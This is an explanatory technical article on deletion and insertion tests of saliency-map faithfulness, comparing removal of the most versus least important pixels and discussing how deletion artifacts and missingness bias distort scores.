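# Removing the Most or the Least Important Pixels in Faithfulness Tests of Saliency Maps

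## How deletion tests work and what the two orders are

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. The network is usually a classifier, and the output is its score for one class, such as "goldfish". Researchers tend to draw the scores as a coloured overlay, which many call a heatmap or an attribution map. People use these maps to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence. This works only if the map is faithful, meaning it reflects what the network actually used and not just what looks plausible to a person.

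Researchers commonly test a saliency map's faithfulness by deleting pixels in order of their scores and observing how the model's output changes. They can delete either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first, and both orders have defenders.

Six methods for making the maps recur in this literature:

- Input gradients, or "vanilla gradients", are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large value marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score.
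- Integrated gradients average those derivatives over a series of images running from a blank reference to the real image, then multiply by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
- Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, which gives a coarse map.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but throws away negative signals at each rectified unit (a unit that outputs zero for negative input) on the way back to the pixels.
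- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses no gradients. It passes the output score itself backwards, layer by layer, under a rule meant to keep the total constant, until every pixel holds a share.

### Why there is no answer key

Saliency methods can give different maps for the same image, and for most photographs nobody has the correct map to compare them with. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls such a ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined" for real datasets, because the right explanation depends on the network, which may have learned an unknown shortcut.

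Comparing a saliency map with human annotations does not reliably show whether the map is faithful to the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. A faithful map would highlight the road too, and would therefore score worse when compared with a box drawn around the car. The absence of something can also be evidence. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that a handwritten 3 lacks the strokes an 8 has on the left, so a faithful map may give high scores to blank paper.

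*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* creates artificial images by pasting circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto cluttered backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds carry no information about the class, so it is reasonable to take the shape as the true explanation. Photographs come with no such guarantee, so the remaining option is to probe the network's behaviour. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, call this approach functional-grounded, as opposed to expert-grounded evaluation, which relies on human judgement.

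### The procedure

A deletion test runs as follows.

1. Compute the saliency map and sort the pixels (or small patches) by score.
2. Delete the first few per cent of them. A network needs a complete image as input, so deleting really means overwriting: each deleted pixel receives a replacement, such as black, the mean colour or a blurred version of the picture.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record its output.
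4. Delete a larger share and record again, until no original pixels remain or the test reaches a preset limit.
5. Plot the output against the share of deleted pixels. This is the deletion curve, and the area under it is the usual score.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, write the second step as P = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M), where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. X is the original image, A is the replacement image, and M is a mask with 1 for every pixel to keep and 0 for every pixel to delete.

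The output in step 3 can be the score or probability of one class, which gives a curve for each image, or accuracy over a set of images. Accuracy changes only when the network's top class changes, so deletion can lower the network's confidence considerably without affecting accuracy. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists three other choices that affect the test: the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether to follow the predicted class or the true one. Most studies delete all the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

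Most-first order deletes the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is good, the network loses its main evidence right away, so the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. Least-first order deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first. A good map should then give a curve that stays flat until near the end, with a large area under it. Deleting pixels in random order gives a baseline. A useful map has to make the curve fall faster than this baseline in most-first order and more slowly in least-first order. Both tests assume that deletion only removes evidence, but in practice it can also disturb the network in other ways.

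### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches that add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output, and a deleted patch adds nothing. One map ranks the patches correctly, and another swaps the top two. The mean of the five recorded values stands in for the area under the curve.

| Ranking and order | 0 deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, most-first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
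| Correct, least-first | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Top two swapped, most-first | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Top two swapped, least-first | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 |

The swap worsens the map's score by 0.02 in both orders. This is because the patches left after k least-first deletions are the ones that 4 − k most-first deletions would remove. When the output is a plain sum, the two outputs therefore add up to 1, and so do the two means. Random order averages 0.5. For such a network, the choice of order cannot change which of two maps scores better. Real networks are not plain sums (two patches may show the same thing, for example), and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the two orders sometimes rank methods differently.

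Even in the additive case, the two orders can give different results if the test stops early, because each then checks only the end of the ranking where it starts. After two deletions, the most-first values are 1, 0.6, 0.3 for the correct map and 1, 0.7, 0.3 for the map that swaps the top two patches, so the test detects the mistake. The least-first values are 1, 0.9, 0.7 for both maps. If the second map had swapped the bottom two patches instead, only the least-first test would have detected the mistake.

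### The original protocol

The idea goes back to Bach and colleagues, the inventors of LRP, who flipped the pixels of black-and-white images one at a time. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs and to regions larger than a pixel, and most later tests are based on their version.

They divided each image into non-overlapping squares of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and ranked the squares by saliency. Then they overwrote the squares with random colour values, from most to least salient, stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this process ten times to even out the randomness. They measured the network's score for the class it had originally predicted, so the test needed no labels. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which contains photographs of objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes.

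Their summary score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, L and averaged over all images,

where f is the class score, x₀ the intact image, xₖ the image after k deletions and L the number of deletions. It measures the average loss of output, so here a larger number is better. In the four-patch example the correct map has an AOPC of 0.60 in most-first order, the complement of its mean of 0.40.

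Samek and colleagues chose most-first order because they cared about the highly relevant regions and considered the order of the irrelevant ones unimportant. Stopping at 15.7% fits that aim. LRP performed best on all three collections, ahead of deconvolution (an older way of projecting a network's activity back onto the pixels) and input gradients. On SUN397, input gradients did worse than random order. The team included some of LRP's inventors. They argue that the test does not favour LRP, because it assumes only that good maps rank pixels by relevance and does not depend on LRP's rule of conserving total relevance.

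That paper uses least-first order only in its appendix, to compare replacements. Samek and colleagues reasoned that a good replacement should destroy the class when applied to relevant regions and leave it intact when applied to irrelevant ones. They therefore measured the area between the least-first and most-first curves under four different replacements, always using LRP maps. Later work used least-first deletion to test the maps themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), for example, defines the AOPC for either order.

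### Deletion and insertion

RISE is a saliency method that covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the network's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores to compare RISE with other saliency methods, and these scores are now more widely used than RISE itself.

The deletion score is a most-first test. The test sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and records the class probability until none are left. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and copies the original pixels back in, again from the top of the ranking. The probability should climb quickly, so a larger area is better.

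On ImageNet with the classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered versions of the image, had 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and a sliding grey window 0.142. Their insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694, 0.677 and 0.662 respectively, so the four methods ranked in the same order on both scores, as they also did on a second network, VGG16.

Insertion is mostly least-first deletion run backwards. Deleting the lowest-ranked share q of the pixels leaves the top 1 − q surrounded by replacement pixels. Inserting the top 1 − q into a canvas made entirely of the same replacement pixels produces the same image. The insertion curve is therefore the least-first curve read from right to left, and the area under it is the same. In the four-patch example, insertion with the correct map gives 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1, which again averages 0.60.

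Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *READ*, a paper on saliency for video networks. They replace deleted regions with a mean value and report insertion and most-first deletion. They leave out least-first deletion because deleting a given share of the input in that order would retain the same regions as inserting the remaining share. Their summary score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the most-first curve. If both curves run over the whole input, this is the same measure as the area between the curves in Samek and colleagues' appendix.

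The identity holds only when both tests use the same replacement, but the original RISE scores use a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because sharp-edged regions on a plain canvas can mislead the classifier, and because starting from a blurred image gave higher insertion scores for every method. They chose a constant for deletion because a good classifier fills in the detail lost when small regions are blurred. The RISE insertion score therefore equals a least-first deletion test with blur, while the RISE deletion score is a most-first test with a constant. Comparing the two scores changes both the order and the replacement.

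### Names to watch for

Samek and colleagues call the two orders most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). These terms are widespread, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats the two orders as the main protocols. Brocki and Chung use "important" instead of "relevant", which gives MIF and LIF. "Pixel-flipping" normally means deleting the most relevant pixels first, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) counts "top-k ablation", "masking top pixels" and the RISE scores as variations on pixel-flipping.

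Removing the most important pixels first is also called positive perturbation, and removing the least important first is called negative perturbation. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* lists both alongside deletion and insertion, with zero as the replacement and steps of 10%. By the identity above, negative perturbation and insertion then use the same altered images. The document mistakenly gives lower values as better for negative perturbation, although by its own description a good map keeps accuracy high.

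The word "deletion" can also refer to either order. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, report a "del-AUC" of 0.257 for their saliency method on one network and a "pixel-deletion" score of 68.1 on another, and cite RISE for both. The del-AUC is a most-first score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, while the pixel-deletion score is a least-first percentage, where higher is better.

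## Why deleting pixels can change the output for the wrong reason

Every deletion also adds something to the image. A black square on a dog's flank removes some fur, but it adds four straight edges and a patch of black. The network's output depends on the whole altered image, so the class score can fall because of the missing fur, the new square, or both. The part of the change caused by lost evidence is the information effect, and the part caused by the look of the deletion is the artifact effect.

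### Sharp edges

ResNet50 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and then slide more filters across the results. Many filters in the first layers respond to edges, which are abrupt changes in brightness or colour. Black replacement pixels create an edge almost everywhere they meet intact pixels.

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blanked out the centre of a dog photograph with zeros and displayed the activity of ResNet50 after an early group of layers. A bright line ran along the top edge of the blanked-out area. They suspect that edge-sensitive filters produce the line, but they did not trace it to particular filters.

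Their proposed repair, layer masking, gives better evidence that edges matter. It runs each layer only on the intact part of the image, plus a thin strip of padding beyond the border. When they filled the strip with averages of the neighbouring values, which avoided an abrupt step, the area under the accuracy curve averaged 0.56. When they filled it with zeros, the area was 0.45. Plain black deletion gave 0.39. The first two tests differ only in the padding, so the abrupt step alone reduced the network's accuracy considerably.

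In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) found that deleting random pixels changed the output about as much as deleting pixels chosen by several saliency methods. They, too, attribute this result to such edges.

### Unfamiliar images

Edges are one way in which an altered image is out-of-distribution, or unlike the images that shaped the network's behaviour in training. Few training sets contain photographs with a third of the pixels blacked out. Accuracy can therefore drop considerably even when the deleted pixels are unimportant, as Brocki and Chung (2023) point out in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. According to *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), this distribution shift often makes poorer maps score better than good ones.

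Gentler replacements such as blur involve a trade-off, which Brocki and Chung describe in their 2022 paper. A slight blur adds almost no artifacts but removes hardly any information, and as the blur gets heavier it removes more but the result approaches a flat colour. They required accuracy to fall to zero on fully blurred images and settled on a blur radius of 14 pixels.

We can't predict how the output will change just from knowing that an image is out-of-distribution. The network could become less confident, or confident in a different prediction.

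### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blanking out pixels shifts a convolutional network's output towards particular wrong classes. They call this missingness bias, because the network uses the blanks as evidence for a class unrelated to the picture.

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels in random, most-first and least-first order. They compared ResNet50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It can process a set of tokens of any size, so for ViT-S they could leave out the tokens of the removed patches. ResNet50 does not allow this, so they blacked the patches out. They used the same removal order for both networks,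 based on a saliency map of a ResNet50.

With half of each image removed at random, ResNet50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. ResNet50 also changed its predictions quickly in all three removal orders, even when the least important pixels were removed first. The team used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close in meaning the new predictions were to the original ones. With a quarter of the image black, ResNet50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture, while those of ViT-S remained related. In one example, ResNet50 classified a partly blackened flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted flatworm twice and sea slug once.

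The shift towards predicting mazes and crosswords is the most convincing part of this evidence. Losing useful pixels could make a network unsure, or make it confuse a flatworm with a sea slug, but it does not explain why the network would predict a crossword. The quick changes in output when the least important patches are removed first are weaker evidence, because the saliency map was only a rough guide to which patches were irrelevant.

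The comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It still showed much less bias than ResNet50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

The bias was about as strong when patches were filled with the mean colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel instead of black. Blurring the patches weakened the bias but did not remove it, though blurred patches also leak some of the original content. Very large patches also weakened it. Other convolutional networks, including VGG16, gave similar results to ResNet50.

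Transformers are not immune when the patches are blacked out. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans the predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when they avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. They measure the bias as

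D_KL(class frequencies on altered images ‖ class frequencies on intact images),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they move apart. A linear correction of the network's outputs removed much of the bias, which suggests that a large part of it is a regular shift. The measure is not a pure reading of the artifact effect, however. Random deletion will sometimes hide a real tumour, and this also raises the share of "healthy" predictions. Errors that cancel out across classes leave the measure at zero.

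Jain and colleagues also ran a most-first deletion test, using maps made by LIME. They tested ResNet50 with its own maps, maps from a second ResNet50 trained from a different random start, maps from ViT-S, and random maps. Deleting by each of the four kinds of map changed the predictions at roughly the same rate, so the test could not distinguish ResNet50's own maps from random ones. When they tested ViT-S by dropping tokens, deleting by its own maps changed the predictions fastest, and deleting by random maps changed few. LIME also works by blanking out parts of the image, so the bias may have spoiled ResNet50's maps as well as the test.

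### The shape of the deleted set

The number of new edges depends on how the deleted pixels are arranged. Suppose a test deletes 100 pixels, no two touching and none at the edge of the image. Each has four intact neighbours, so the deletion creates 400 borders between deleted and intact pixels. If the 100 pixels instead form a 10 × 10 block, the deletion creates only 40. Isolated squares s pixels wide create 4/s borders per deleted pixel, which is 4 for single pixels, 0.44 for the 9 × 9 squares that Samek and colleagues used, and 0.25 for 16 × 16 patches.

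The gap is much larger at the scale of a real test. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels. If a test deletes a share q of the pixels at random, a pair becomes a border when exactly one of its two pixels is deleted, which has a probability of about 2q(1 − q). Deleting 9,000 pixels, or 18% of the image, at random therefore creates about 29,400 borders, while deleting a single square block of the same area creates about 380.

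This accounts only for geometry. How much each border changes the output depends on the network, and the overall pattern also matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured accuracy when deleting either 16 × 16 patches or irregular segments that group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They took the saliency scores from an existing collection of maps for ImageNet. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for ResNet50.

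| Deleted units and method | Random | Most-first | Least-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square patches, black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Square patches, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |
| Irregular segments, black | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |
| Irregular segments, layer masking | 0.551 | 0.159 | 0.806 |

With black square patches, random deletion did more damage than deleting the most salient patches first. Random scores would therefore count as the better map under the usual interpretation of the test. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches tend to be next to each other and form one blot. Switching to either layer masking or irregular segments was enough to make deleting the most salient regions first do more damage than random deletion.

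The outline of a deletion can also carry information, and this artifact can raise the score of the correct class as well as lower it. Blacking out exactly the sunglasses in a photograph leaves a black shape like a pair of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared such object-shaped blanks with the same blanks cut into four pieces and moved to opposite corners. For sunglasses and obelisks, blacking or greying out the object reduced accuracy less than layer masking did, because the shape and colour of the blank still suggested the right class. For some birds, the blank suggested a wrong class. With black replacement, for example, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

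### Random deletion against saliency maps

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* tested whether scattered deletion gets an unfair advantage. Using VGG16 and the ImageNet validation images at 224 × 224 pixels, it compared deleting pixels at random with deleting the most important pixels first, as ranked by each of six saliency methods. It ran the comparison once with zeros replacing the deleted pixels and once with random noise.

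At first, random deletion lowered the class score quite fast compared with the saliency methods, and faster than Grad-CAM, even though it should be the slowest. This advantage faded as more pixels were deleted. Among the six saliency methods, input gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution always did better than the other three. The top pixels of the better three are isolated, like randomly chosen ones, while those of Grad-CAM and the other two methods form continuous areas.

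The winners might simply have found better pixels. To check this, the study added a "reference" variant, which keeps the deletions in the region that Grad-CAM marks as important but scatters them:

1. Take the N highest-scoring pixels of the Grad-CAM map, with N between 15,000 and 30,000, or 30% to 60% of the image.
2. Delete n of these pixels, chosen at random.
3. Compare the result with deleting the top n pixels of the same map in the normal way.

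The reference variant lowered the output more than plain Grad-CAM order and fully random order did, for every N tested. Yet Grad-CAM ranks the pixels the variant deletes lower, on average, than those deleted in plain Grad-CAM order. Only a share n/N of the variant's deleted pixels is expected to be among the map's top n. If only the ranking mattered, and Grad-CAM ranked the pixels correctly, the variant should have lowered the output less than plain Grad-CAM order did.

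The advantage over plain Grad-CAM was largest when n was about half of N. We would expect this if the advantage came from the number of borders, since random deletion within a region creates the most borders when half of its pixels are gone. But this is weak evidence, because the two procedures delete exactly the same pixels at n = 0 and at n = N, so any advantage has to peak somewhere in between.

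The study concludes that isolation and the information in the pixels both contribute greatly to the fall in output, but notes that it could not vary the location, isolation and number of deleted pixels independently. Scattered deletions reach more parts of an object than one compact block does, so they may also remove more information, which could explain part of the reference variant's advantage.

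### Why the top of a ranking is especially exposed

Most-first deletion starts with whatever pixels the map scores highest. For gradient-based maps there are two reasons to expect strong artifacts from these pixels.

The first is scatter, the fine-grained, rapidly alternating detail in gradients. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured this detail and traced it mainly to max-pooling. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the gradient flows back to that value's position and skips the ones beside it. Networks that average the values instead had clearly less of this detail. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern to a trained one, so the scatter comes largely from the architecture and not from anything the network has learned about objects.

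The scattered pixels can still lie mostly on the object. Brocki and Chung (2023) show this for one randomly picked image, a photograph of beef tartare. The pixels with the strongest positive and negative scores, about 2% of the image each, fell mostly within the dish and were closely intermixed. Deleting such pixels would leave many small holes in the object, which would create more edges than one large hole of the same total area.

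The second reason is sensitivity, which follows from the definition of a gradient. For a small change ε to the image,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x),

where f is the class score and ∇f(x) is its gradient. Setting pixel i to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so the predicted change in the score is −xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Some maps use exactly xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ as the pixel's score. Most-first deletion with such a map and a zero replacement picks the pixels whose removal, according to this approximation, lowers the output the most.

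An adversarial example is an image with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence, although a person may not notice the change. Adversarial attacks use the same gradient as gradient-based saliency methods. Brocki and Chung consider deletion artifacts closely related to adversarial examples. They also cite an argument that certain saliency methods do well in deletion tests because they trigger artifacts strongly, rather than because they describe the network faithfully.

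This last step is an inference. An attacker chooses the direction of every change and keeps the changes tiny. A deletion test instead sets each pixel to a fixed value, often so far from the original that the approximation above may no longer hold. If a map ranks pixels by the size of the gradient and ignores its sign, deleting a top pixel could just as well raise the score as lower it. Jain and colleagues also found missingness bias in a ResNet50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network resist such attacks, so the bias is not just adversarial sensitivity. Brocki and Chung's 2022 paper assumes that deletion artifacts, unlike adversarial changes found by optimisation, are not specific to the image, and its estimate of the size of the artifact effect depends on that assumption.

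### Splitting the loss into two parts

Brocki and Chung introduced a notation that keeps the two effects apart. Let F be the loss in most-first order, measured as the area above the accuracy curve up to a chosen share of deleted pixels. Let U be the same area in least-first order. Then

F = F_I + F_A

U = U_I + U_A

where I marks the information effect and A the artifact effect. A faithful map should have a large F_I, because its top pixels hold the evidence, and a small U_I. The artifact terms cover whatever part of the loss does not come from removing information the network was using, so the sums hold by definition. Only F and U can be observed.

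Suppose, with invented numbers, that one map has a loss of 0.30 from removed evidence (F_I) and 0.10 from deletion artifacts (F_A). A second map, with more scattered scores, has F_I = 0.20 and F_A = 0.25. The test measures total losses of 0.40 and 0.45, so it ranks the second map higher even though that map found less of the evidence. Training the network on images with deletions can reduce F_A, but it also changes the network being tested.

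Brocki and Chung assume that F_I and U_I are never negative, so the artifact effect cannot exceed the observed loss. This is reasonable if deletion only removes evidence for the class. But some maps also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and least-first order deletes those pixels first. In their 2023 paper, Brocki and Chung tested such maps on a ResNet50 trained on photographs of food. In the ordinary network, the class score fell as soon as least-first deletion began. In a network trained with randomly deleted pixels, the score rose and then fell under least-first deletion, but did not rise under random deletion. They suggest that removing evidence against the class should raise the score in the ordinary network too, but that artifacts outweigh the gain. If so, U_I is negative at first, and U_A is larger than the observed loss.

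## The case for removing the least important pixels

Scattered deletions disturb a network more than compact ones, so when the most important pixels are deleted first, a map can score well just because its top pixels are scattered. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proposed deleting the lowest-scoring pixels instead. Deleting the pixels that a good map scores lowest should change the output as little as possible, so artifacts from the deletion lower a map's score.

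### Srinivas and Fleuret's test

Srinivas and Fleuret tested saliency maps on VGG-16 by replacing pixels in ImageNet photographs with black, starting with the most important. They found that deleting random pixels changed the output about as much as deleting those ranked highest by several saliency methods. With this kind of test, it is hard to tell a map that finds the evidence from one whose deletions merely cause artifacts.

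In their version, they black out the k pixels with the lowest scores and compare the network's output before and after:

change = |f(x) − f(xₖ)| / |f(x)|,

where f is the output for the network's most confident class, x the original image and xₖ the altered one. Lower is better. Because of the absolute value, a rise in the output counts against a map as much as a fall. This suits maps that score pixels by the strength of their effect and ignore its sign.

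One such map is FullGrad, the saliency method that Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in the same paper. It starts from an exact formula for networks of rectified units:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b,

where b stands for the biases, the constants that the network adds at its units. The first term gives a value for every pixel, and the second gives a value for every position in every feature map. FullGrad takes the absolute values, rescales each of these maps to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds them all together.

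*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* compares FullGrad with Grad-CAM, input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the ImageNet validation images. It also includes random deletion, to estimate how much of the change in output comes from artifacts. Deleting the pixels that FullGrad ranked least important changed the output least. The paper's conference poster plots the curves on a logarithmic scale marked at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of pixels deleted, so the comparison mostly tests the pixels at the very bottom of each ranking.

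Srinivas and Fleuret claimed only that removing the least important pixels first "partially decouples" artifacts from the removal of salient pixels. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* asked why blacking out the least important pixels would not also create sharp edges, and wanted a direct comparison of the two orders. Another pointed out that the experiments used only VGG-16. The published paper describes in words what happens when the most important pixels are removed first, but shows no curves for it.

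The reviewer was right that removing low-scoring pixels also creates edges. Blacking out the bottom 80% of a ranking creates as many borders as blacking out the top 20%, because the dividing line is the same. Random deletion also gives the same average curve in both orders, since a random ranking has no real top or bottom. To beat random deletion, a good map has to do more damage in most-first order and less in least-first order. Random deletion already does a lot of damage, so a good map has more room to stand out in least-first order.

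Balasubramanian and Feizi's results with black squares fit this account, because the same maps looked worse than random when the most important pixels were removed first and much better than random when the least important pixels were removed first.

### Two complications

A year later, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, added the condition that testers should measure the change in probabilities or accuracy, not in logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a network with two classes has logits of 5 and 3, and deletion lowers them to 3 and 1, the top logit falls by 40%, but the probability of the top class stays at 0.88.

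They also show that logits can be read as a measure of how typical an image is of a class. The change in a logit then compares how typical the altered and original images are. A least-first test that uses logits would therefore reward deletions that keep the image looking typical, even if those deletions don't affect the network's ability to tell classes apart.

The other complication is that integrated gradients did best in their least-first test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. It had the lowest average fractional change in output, the measure given in the table.

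| Share of pixels deleted | Random | Input gradients | FullGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that integrated gradients benefit because the digits are almost purely black and white and the replacement is black. The method's definition supports this. With a black reference, a black pixel is identical to the reference, so it scores exactly zero. If pixels are ranked by absolute score, the test starts by blacking out pixels that are already black, which can't change the output whatever the network has learned.

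Results also depend on how the scores are processed. On MNIST, Srinivas and Fleuret found that FullGrad did better in the least-first test with absolute values than without them. The reverse held when they used the maps to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting selected pixels, a task that depends on the sign of the evidence. They advise choosing the processing to suit the measure that matters for the application. This is reasonable for someone using the maps, but it means a good least-first score partly reflects choices made with that test in mind.

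### Earlier and later uses

Researchers had masked low-scoring pixels before FullGrad, for a simpler reason. Ikeno and Hara (2018), in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, reasoned that if a map gives high scores to the relevant parts of an image, greying out everything else should not change the network's decision. They did not mention artifacts. They tested VGG16 on 200 animal photographs, following the set-up of *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation* (2018), and counted how many changed class as they greyed out more pixels.

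With their own saliency method, replacing even half the pixels with grey changed almost no decisions. The method did better than nine others, including SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LRP. Replacing pixels with black or white gave similar results.

However, their method and their test have nearly the same goal. The method gives each pixel a range of allowed values and makes these ranges as wide as possible, while requiring the network's decision to stay the same for every combination of values within them. The pixels with the widest ranges get the lowest scores. The test then changes those same pixels and checks whether the decision stays the same. The good result shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that the method would beat others on a test it was not built to pass.

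Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) adopted the argument about artifacts in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. Their saliency method, PruneGrad, switches off the units that contribute least to the output for a given image, then computes the input gradient of the reduced network. Like Srinivas and Fleuret, they deleted pixels from the lowest score upwards and measured the absolute fractional change in output. Deleting pixels by PruneGrad's scores changed the output least on all three image collections: CIFAR with a small ResNet, and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and ImageNet with ResNet50.

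Khakzar and colleagues avoid most-first order, citing the FullGrad result, and do not repeat the comparison of the two orders. Their study therefore extends the least-first test to other networks but adds no new evidence that most-first order is more prone to artifacts.

Proponents say the test measures a method's specificity, meaning whether low-scoring pixels are really unimportant. In statistics, specificity would be the share of all unimportant pixels that the map ranks low, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose 80 of an image's 100 patches are irrelevant, and a test deletes only the ten ranked lowest. If all ten are irrelevant, the map passes, even if it ranks many of the other 70 irrelevant patches above the relevant ones. Only a test that deletes more patches would reveal this error.

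Least-first deletion remains in use, often next to most-first deletion. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, reports both for vision transformers.

### Which way artifacts push the score

Brocki and Chung's split of the loss into an information effect and an artifact effect helps explain the argument for least-first order. Artifacts raise a map's score in most-first order, where a larger loss is better, but lower it in least-first order, where a smaller loss is better.

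Take two maps with invented numbers. Map A is scattered, and map B is compact.

| Map | Deleted pixels | Information effect | Artifact effect | Observed loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (scattered) | Top | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| B (compact) | Top | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A (scattered) | Bottom | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B (compact) | Bottom | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

B is the better map because its top pixels hold more of the evidence and its bottom pixels hold less. Most-first order still ranks A higher, because 0.45 is larger than 0.35, but least-first order ranks B higher, because 0.10 is smaller than 0.35.

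The two tests also differ in what a good score shows. If neither effect is negative, the observed loss is an upper limit on the information effect. B's least-first loss of 0.10 then means that its bottom pixels held at most 0.10 of evidence. A's most-first loss of 0.45 does not show that its top pixels held any evidence, since artifacts could in principle account for the whole loss. When scores are bad, the most-first test is more conclusive. A small most-first loss shows that the top pixels held little evidence, while a large least-first loss could come from lost evidence or from artifacts.

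This guarantee fails when artifacts help the network. Late in a least-first test, only the top pixels remain on a plain background, and their outline may reveal the object. To avoid this problem, *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) starts insertion from a blurred image, as RISE does, instead of a grey canvas. Since insertion is least-first deletion run backwards, a least-first test with grey replacement has the same problem. Retraining does not remove it because, as Rong and colleagues point out, the shape of the deleted area contains information that raises the retrained network's least-first score.

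### The advantage of smooth maps

Removing the least important pixels first reverses the bias but does not eliminate it. A smooth, compact map scores better partly because deleting the pixels it ranks lowest causes few artifacts.

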